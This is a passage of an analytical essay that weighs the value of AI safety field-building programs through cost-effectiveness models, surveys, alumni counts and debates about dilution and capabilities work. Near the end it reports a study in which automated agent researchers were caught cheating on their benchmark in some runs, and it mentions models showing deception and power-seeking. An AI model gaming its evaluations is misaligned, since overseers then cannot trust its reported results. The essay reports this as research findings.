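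A reader asked how the center had arrived at the numbers of people who change topic. The modelers described this procedure and added that the ranking of the professional programs did not depend on it much, because the assumed effects on relevance differed between programs by a factor of only about 2, while cost per participant differed by a factor of about 20. The reader was not satisfied, since the real effects could differ by a factor of 100 and the reader did not know why the practitioners believed what they did. This objection seems right, because the ratio between two guesses is weak evidence of the ratio between the real effects.

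The other sensitivity tests were milder. The center raised or lowered fixed costs, and the gap in value between scientists and other researchers, by a factor of about three. It made smaller changes to wages, hours and job prospects. The student results mostly changed by less than a factor of three. The results for the social varied more, because half its budget was fixed cost and higher wages could leave no money for attendees.

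A program's average cost-effectiveness can also be a poor guide to whether to expand it. The center considered a version of the workshop with $75,000 less prize money, which would cost $35,000 and yield 250 QARYs instead of 360. The extra $75,000 in prizes therefore buys 110 QARYs, or about 1,500 per $1 million, less than half the workshop's average. The social is even harder to scale up, and the center concluded that someone with a sizable budget should probably fund several kinds of program.

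The Center for AI Safety has continued to run several kinds of program. By its own count, about 300 researchers came to each of two socials in 2023, and more than 200 came to socials in 2024. It also ran another NeurIPS workshop in 2024 and launched a competition with $250,000 in prizes. Neither of its two annual reviews reports whether anyone who came to a social changed research topic.

### How fast research loses value

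The center set its research discount rate at 20%, meaning that research loses 20% of its value with each year of delay. The rate rests more on how research fields grow than on AI arriving soon. New fields often grow exponentially at first, so early work is more neglected and has more influence on what follows. The center thought it reasonable to suppose that interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, would have 20% more researchers if work on it had begun a year earlier. It also considered 30% plausible, and said that a shorter time to advanced AI would raise the rate.

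That case for discounting a recruit's future work relies partly on early research itself attracting more researchers. McAleese later estimated that technical safety staff grew by 21% a year, which is close to the center's figure, but a growing headcount doesn't show that each year's research is worth a fifth less than the previous year's.

Others hold that the best safety work needs more advanced models and better concepts, which will only come later. The center replied that language models in 2023 already showed forms of deception and power-seeking, and that benchmarks would remain useful even if AI systems changed. It acknowledged that its rate was not a consensus view.

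An undergraduate about to start the third year of college would finish a PhD in about eight years. At the center's rate, a year of research then is worth about 1/6 of a year today (0.8⁸). Someone who thinks research becomes 20% *more* valuable each year would value it at about 4.3 years today (1.2⁸), which is about 26 times as much.

Changing the rate does not change the ranking of the professional programs, which all start affecting research immediately. Among the student programs, the student group ranks first at very high rates and ties for last at very low ones. High rates also favor professional programs over student programs, while at very low rates undergraduate stipends rank first overall.

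The discount rate matters even more when comparing the stipends with direct work, because the funded scientist does a year of research now. Before the final stage of adjustments, the stipends scored 18,000 per $1 million and the scientist baseline would have scored 200, a lead of 90 to 1. The final stage reduces that lead to 2 to 1. Research eight years away is worth about a third as much at a 30% rate as at 20%, so at 30% the stipends would probably lose to the baseline if most of their benefit comes after a PhD.

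### Money and time

This framework assigns no value to work by politicians, lobbyists and military leaders, so a student group gets no credit if its best member goes on to lobby for an AI safety law. The center clearly thinks such work matters, since its advocacy arm co-sponsored SB-1047 in 2024. The center suggested setting a fixed exchange rate between QARYs and other goods, but did not propose a rate.

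The models also compare ways to spend money, while the multiplier argument is about how a person should spend time, so a program can be an excellent use of $50,000 and still be a poor use of a particular researcher's year. The center did not convert between money and time, but its figures allow a rough conversion.

The imaginary scientist's year of research on trojans is worth 84 QARYs. Suppose this person could instead spend the year running the student group, which would not exist otherwise, using $350,000 from someone else that is available only for the group. The group yields 50 QARYs, so the scientist should stay in research. An average scientist working on trojans would give up only 8.4 QARYs and should run the group. The two options are equally valuable for a scientist with about six times average ability.

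The stipends look less cost-effective once mentors' time counts as a cost. According to *CAIS Field Building*, the center's list of projects, each stipend is a $2,000 scholarship for a student who has already found a research mentor. The model's $48,000 for variable costs pays for about 24 scholarships and leaves nothing for the mentors. Each student yields about 0.7 QARYs. That benefit would be canceled by the loss of about 1,400 hours of research by an average scientist in adversarial robustness, or 14 hours by the baseline's gifted trojans researcher, whose every hour is worth 100 ordinary ones.

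## What surveys and program records show

The 2023 models depend on guesses about how much a program changes what its participants do afterward. Most of the data on this comes from people in the field describing how they entered it, and from programs' counts of their alumni.

Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team ran the largest survey, mainly to evaluate its own grants. In 2020 and again in 2023, it asked people who worked on global catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, what had shaped their careers. The 2023 sample of 329 people included staff at AI companies and safety organizations, as well as people early in their careers. They listed their top four influences without being shown a list of options, and some gave answers such as "my partner".

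Bergal reports in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* that 60% of the 329 named a program or organization that the team was funding. University groups were named most often (25%), followed by 80,000 Hours (20%), effective altruism conferences (12%), and the writing of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on AI risk (11%). The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord, whose books on the subject came from their research, were each named by 4%. Only 2% named MATS, but it was very new, and the answers mostly describe influences from 2020 to 2022.

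These percentages are hard to convert into p, the added chance that someone joins. Nearly everyone in the sample had joined the field or was on the way, so the answers don't cover students who went to the same groups and then chose other careers. A group that persuades one member in ten could therefore get the same score as a group twenty times its size that persuades one in two hundred. The survey also had no comparison group of similar people whom no program had reached, so nobody can tell how many of the 60% would have joined anyway. Finally, the evaluator was also the funder. Bergal says the team found respondents in an ad hoc way, partly through field-building organizations, and that knowing who was asking may have led people to think of programs the team funded.

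Bergal also collected testimonials, which are openly cherry-picked but address what would have happened otherwise. Marius Hobbhahn, founder of the safety organization Apollo Research, said that "Apollo definitely wouldn't exist without MATS", and also credited personal grants and people who urged him to try. Neel Nanda, now at Google DeepMind, nearly took a job in finance. His account includes a student group, a call with 80,000 Hours and a year of internships, but he felt sure he would stay in the field only after working under Chris Olah, an Anthropic researcher doing direct work.

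### Counting alumni

80,000 Hours bases much of its case on BlueDot, which has run courses on AI safety since 2021. With a staff of seven, BlueDot has reached over 7,000 people, and almost 1,000 of them now work on AI safety full-time. 80,000 Hours assumes that the courses made each of the 1,000 about 10% more likely to join the field, and so credits BlueDot with the equivalent of nearly 100 careers. It acknowledges that a full calculation would also account for alumni who have yet to join, alumni who will leave, and the work of facilitators who are not on staff.

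For that sum to work, about one in ten of the 1,000 must be someone who would not otherwise be in the field. The 10% is an assumption, and if the true figure is 1%, BlueDot gets credit for only 10 careers. Suppose seven people worked there for all five years, which overstates the effort if the team used to be smaller. At 10%, each year of staff time produced almost three extra careers, and at 1%, about 0.3. With the 20% discount, the break-even calculation required a quarter of an equally good career for each year of recruiting. At 10%, BlueDot's staff therefore come out ahead even if a typical recruit is a tenth as productive as they would have been in research. At 1%, the typical recruit has to be almost 90% as productive. (This ignores training time and whatever the recruits would have done instead.)

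The figure of 1,000 also looks high beside McAleese's estimate that the whole field had about 1,100 full-time equivalents in 2025. That estimate is probably too low, and BlueDot may count jobs generously, but a large part of the field seems to have taken one of its courses. The alumni count would look the same whether the courses bring people into the field or attract people who are already on their way in.

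Kairos, which supports student groups and runs SPAR, a large remote mentorship program, screened its alumni more strictly. An AI agent searched for former participants with full-time jobs in AI safety, and staff then checked each one, keeping only those at organizations they considered committed to the mission. About 80 people remained. Kairos published this count when it announced $50 million from Coefficient Giving. It believes it was the main route into the field for a very large fraction of them, based on surveys it runs before and after its own program and on the fact that many had dealt with no other program.

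None of these records includes rejected applicants, and none of the programs assigned places at random. Applicants who barely got in are probably much like those who barely missed, so comparing the two groups a few years later would come far closer to measuring p. MATS could make this comparison. Its *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* reports that about 600 applicants for empirical research reached the third stage of selection for the summer 2026 cohort, and a cohort has only about 120 places. Kidd has suggested following the alumni of several programs over time. That would help compare the programs, but it would still need a comparison group of people who attended none of them.

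### What AI Safety Camp paid for a new researcher

Sam Holton assessed AI Safety Camp, where newcomers join a small team for a research project, and made more effort to estimate what would have happened without the camp. The camp's organizers commissioned the assessment from Arb Research, whose directors are camp alumni, though Holton investigated independently of them.

Holton looked up the publications of 101 attendees of three online camps and found that 21 had first published on AI after their camp. Removing everyone with earlier research experience in AI or a related field left 8 people (7.9% of the 101) who had plausibly changed direction. Four of 24 survey respondents (17%) called the camp pivotal, but if the camp converted none of the people who didn't respond, the rate falls to 4 in 249 (1.6%). Holton estimated the conversion rate at 5–10%, with 70% confidence.

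A camp for 100 people cost between $60,000 and $300,000. Holton's middle estimates were therefore $12,000 and $30,000 per new researcher, and the lowest and highest were $6,000 and $60,000. By comparison, grants from the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports many independent safety researchers, came to about $80,000 per researcher per year.

Whether that is a good deal depends on who pays for the research afterwards. If a university or a company does, the camp's funder gets years of work for the price of the training. If the same funder has to pay, it spends $30,000 on training and then $80,000 a year. That is worthwhile only if the newcomer's projects are better than those already waiting for money. Holton guessed that producing researchers was the better use of money, but said the quality of their work was too hard to assess.

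Counting all 8 people may also overstate the effect, because they had all applied to a camp about AI safety and some would probably have entered the field another way. If half of them would have, the cost per new researcher doubles.

In the comments on the assessment, Holton converted the result into the Center for AI Safety's units. Ten years of research for $30,000 is 333 QARYs per $1 million. That is close to the center's score for undergraduate research stipends (340) and far above its score for MLSS (19), the undergraduate summer course that Holton thought was similar. A reader then pointed out that the center discounts by 20% a year and counts an engineer as a tenth of a scientist. In response, Holton cut the ten years to 4.5 and then halved the total, which gives about 75. If recruits need three years before they start, that falls to about 38, close to the 35 for paying a PhD student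 and far below the 170 for paying a research scientist.

Even this comparison makes different assumptions about the two groups. Holton's recruits have average ability and work on topics of average relevance, while the center's PhD student and scientist have ten times the ability and work on a topic ten times as relevant. If the recruits worked on the center's topic, with no change in ability, their score would rise from 38 to 380.

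### Quality and dilution

Alumni counts give every recruit equal weight. If talent is as heavy-tailed as 80,000 Hours believes, a program that finds two exceptional people may do more good than a program that finds forty ordinary ones. Some people worry that rapid growth makes exceptional people harder to find or keep.

In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd admits to not really understanding this worry. Grantmakers and advanced programs can keep their standards high, most smart people are still outside the field, and more researchers would probably do more good in total even if the average fell. For example, if 100 researchers each produce 1 unit of work and another 100 join who each produce 0.2, the average falls to 0.6 but the total rises from 100 to 120. The newcomers would lower the total only if they reduced the output of the first 100 by more than a fifth.

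Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organization behind LessWrong, thinks this kind of damage is a real danger. He says that when a program rejects people who feel entitled to a place in the field, they learn to imitate whatever selectors look for, or push for lower standards, rather than leave. This makes every signal of quality less reliable. Another commenter added that screening takes up skilled people's time and that newcomers need strong peers to learn from.

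Kidd replied that MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025, and that mentors' ratings, coding scores and job placements had all improved. This didn't persuade Habryka, who said acceptance rates would also fall if more people were trying to game the program. He thought the median participant had obviously become a worse contributor, and claimed that half of recent participants couldn't really explain why AI might be an existential risk. Kidd called this incorrect but agreed that mentors increasingly want people who can run machine learning experiments, and welcomed this. Someone who had attended both the fourth and eighth cohorts guessed that quality had slipped a little, with fewer people who stood out but also fewer who were very incompetent. Kidd and Habryka seem to be measuring different things, so both could be right about the trend they describe.

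The trained researchers may not all find research jobs. Programs expected to train 2,000 research fellows in 2026, and about 300 fellows of other kinds, according to an estimate by Kairos and Constellation. The research fellows alone would outnumber the entire field as McAleese counted it a year earlier, though some people attend several programs. Kairos and Constellation think each additional researcher now adds less than before, especially outside the top 10%. In their experience, research vacancies often attract dozens of qualified applicants, while other vacancies attract between zero and five. They were launching a program for generalists at the time, which gave them an interest in making this argument.

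Kidd's figures from late 2025 are consistent with this. Applications to become MATS fellows were growing 1.8-fold a year and applications to become mentors 2.2-fold, but the number of working researchers was growing only 1.25-fold. Kidd concludes that training programs and founders are the main constraint. If the shortage is of jobs, though, training one more researcher mostly changes who gets hired, while a founder creates new jobs. The figures would then be a good argument for programs that produce founders, but a fairly weak one for another research fellowship.

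### Recruits who go on to build AI

One commenter on Kidd's post helped with workshops that recruited for MIRI, an early AI safety institute, from 2018 to 2020. The clearest effect the commenter could recall was on a participant who seemed uninterested in safety work at first but had decided to do it by the end. A few months later, the participant left a job outside machine learning to work on making AI more capable at OpenAI. The commenter still guessed that the workshops had done more good than harm, but pointed out that recruiters spend little time getting to know the people they influence and have almost no control over what those people do next.

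Kidd estimates that 80% of MATS alumni work on AI safety and about 2% work on capabilities at the leading AI companies. In a March 2026 comment on Bergal's post, someone from MATS said that eight alumni work in safety jobs for every one in a capabilities job. If 80% are still in safety, that ratio implies about 10% are in capabilities. The two estimates may differ because the second covers more employers.

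Defenders of field-building reply that even a fairly bad ratio of new capabilities researchers to new safety researchers is acceptable, because far more people already work on capabilities. If 10,000 people work on capabilities and 1,000 on safety, a program that adds 500 to each increases the first group by 5% and the second by 50%. The commenter from MATS thought that one typical new safety researcher might offset about 100 new capabilities researchers. A skeptic commenting on Kairos's announcement doubted that such ratios settle anything, because if AI companies need a certain amount of safety work before they can release stronger models, supplying more of it may let them move faster.

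The records are harder to interpret because people disagree about what counts as safety work. About 22% of MATS alumni do safety work at for-profit companies, and Kidd counts them as successes. Habryka thinks that researchers at the leading companies have come under pressure to understate the risks, and that sending them more people has set the field back. On his view, a good part of Kidd's 80% should count as harm rather than success.

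The largest charge against field-building came from another commenter under Bergal's post, who argued that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were, loosely speaking, products of earlier efforts to interest people in AI risk, and that if they count, field-building has probably done more harm than good. Bergal answered that anyone who blames field-building for the companies must also credit it with the wider movement concerned about catastrophic risk. Bergal thinks that without that movement, the world would have gained little time and would face the same dangers with less awareness of them. Bergal also expects any effect field-building has on AI development to be much smaller in future, because so many people and so much money are already going into AI.

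Habryka similarly argued that benefits should be counted as broadly as costs, but he was less sure of the result and found it "pretty plausible" that the total was strongly negative. He thinks some field-building is predictably very good and some predictably very bad. His rough test is whether a program sends people to places where the incentives favor building more powerful AI or gaining personal power, or to places where their main job is to help others understand what is happening. Neither Bergal nor Habryka estimates how much sooner the companies appeared because of field-building, and it is hard to see how anyone could.

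### Recruits and automated research

AI systems can now do some safety research themselves, which may reduce what a recruit adds. The commenter under Bergal's post who expected about half of new entrants to lag behind AI permanently got replies from other readers. One thought that very little of the good done by people in AI safety comes from their research, and that newcomers can use AI models to close gaps in their knowledge. The commenter answered that mentors would gain nothing from working with people who can't contribute to research, and that an AI agent might soon replace even a human who manages other agents, if that human lacks some minimum of background.

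Kairos's estimates give some support to Bergal's own answer that newcomers often do useful work within a year. When Kairos started in 2024, it expected the best people in its programs to take one to three years to have an impact. It now estimates five to nine months. That estimate covers only the most promising participants, roughly the top tenth in SPAR, and it seems to reflect how quickly they move into safety work more than how good their work is. Some drop out of university to make the move.

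*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides evidence on the other side. It describes automated researchers built from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Each team of five agents worked on one of ten known failures, such as deception or sycophancy, in small open models. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, ran it for about half an hour on one GPU, checked the scores and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

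For comparison, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, who each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results. An agent costs about $4 an hour in model fees, so five agents working for 6.4 hours cost about $130, excluding GPUs. Eight hours of a human researcher's time costs $1,200 at the study's rate of $150 an hour.

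Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. The humans had no chance to test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 attempts, which overstates their typical performance. The researchers also caught the agents cheating in 2.4% of runs and excluded those runs. And people had already done much of the work by building the benchmarks that define success. Chen and colleagues propose that humans choose what to measure, agents search for methods, and humans then refine those methods.

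Still, automation makes a common kind of recruit less valuable. Running experiments toward a measurable goal is close to what Kidd says MATS mostly trains people to do, and he expects AI to take over or supplement more of that work. Automation also reduces the value of an established researcher's future experiments, but it probably reduces the value of recruiting by more, because a recruit's useful years start later.

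Humans still have an advantage in judging which research is worth doing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had experienced safety researchers compare pairs of research proposals, discuss their disagreements, and score the proposals again. They kept 92 pairs on which the researchers felt strongly. They estimate that an experienced researcher agrees with the resulting labels 77% of the time, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time. With so few pairs, guessing would usually score between about 40% and 60%, so the model was barely distinguishable from chance.

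*IdeaTaste* (2026) supports the same conclusion for research more broadly. It compared more than 90,000 proposals, written by six models from literature with a 2025 cutoff, with what researchers published in 2026. The models could identify the topics researchers went on to study but rarely the concrete approaches. Experts who didn't know which proposals came from AI marked the AI proposals down most on their chance of success, and they gave the lowest ratings to ideas that no human paper shared.

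The sooner recruits develop such judgment, the more this helps the case for recruiting. The 77% that Baig and colleagues report is for experienced researchers, and someone in their first year of safety work might do no better than the models.
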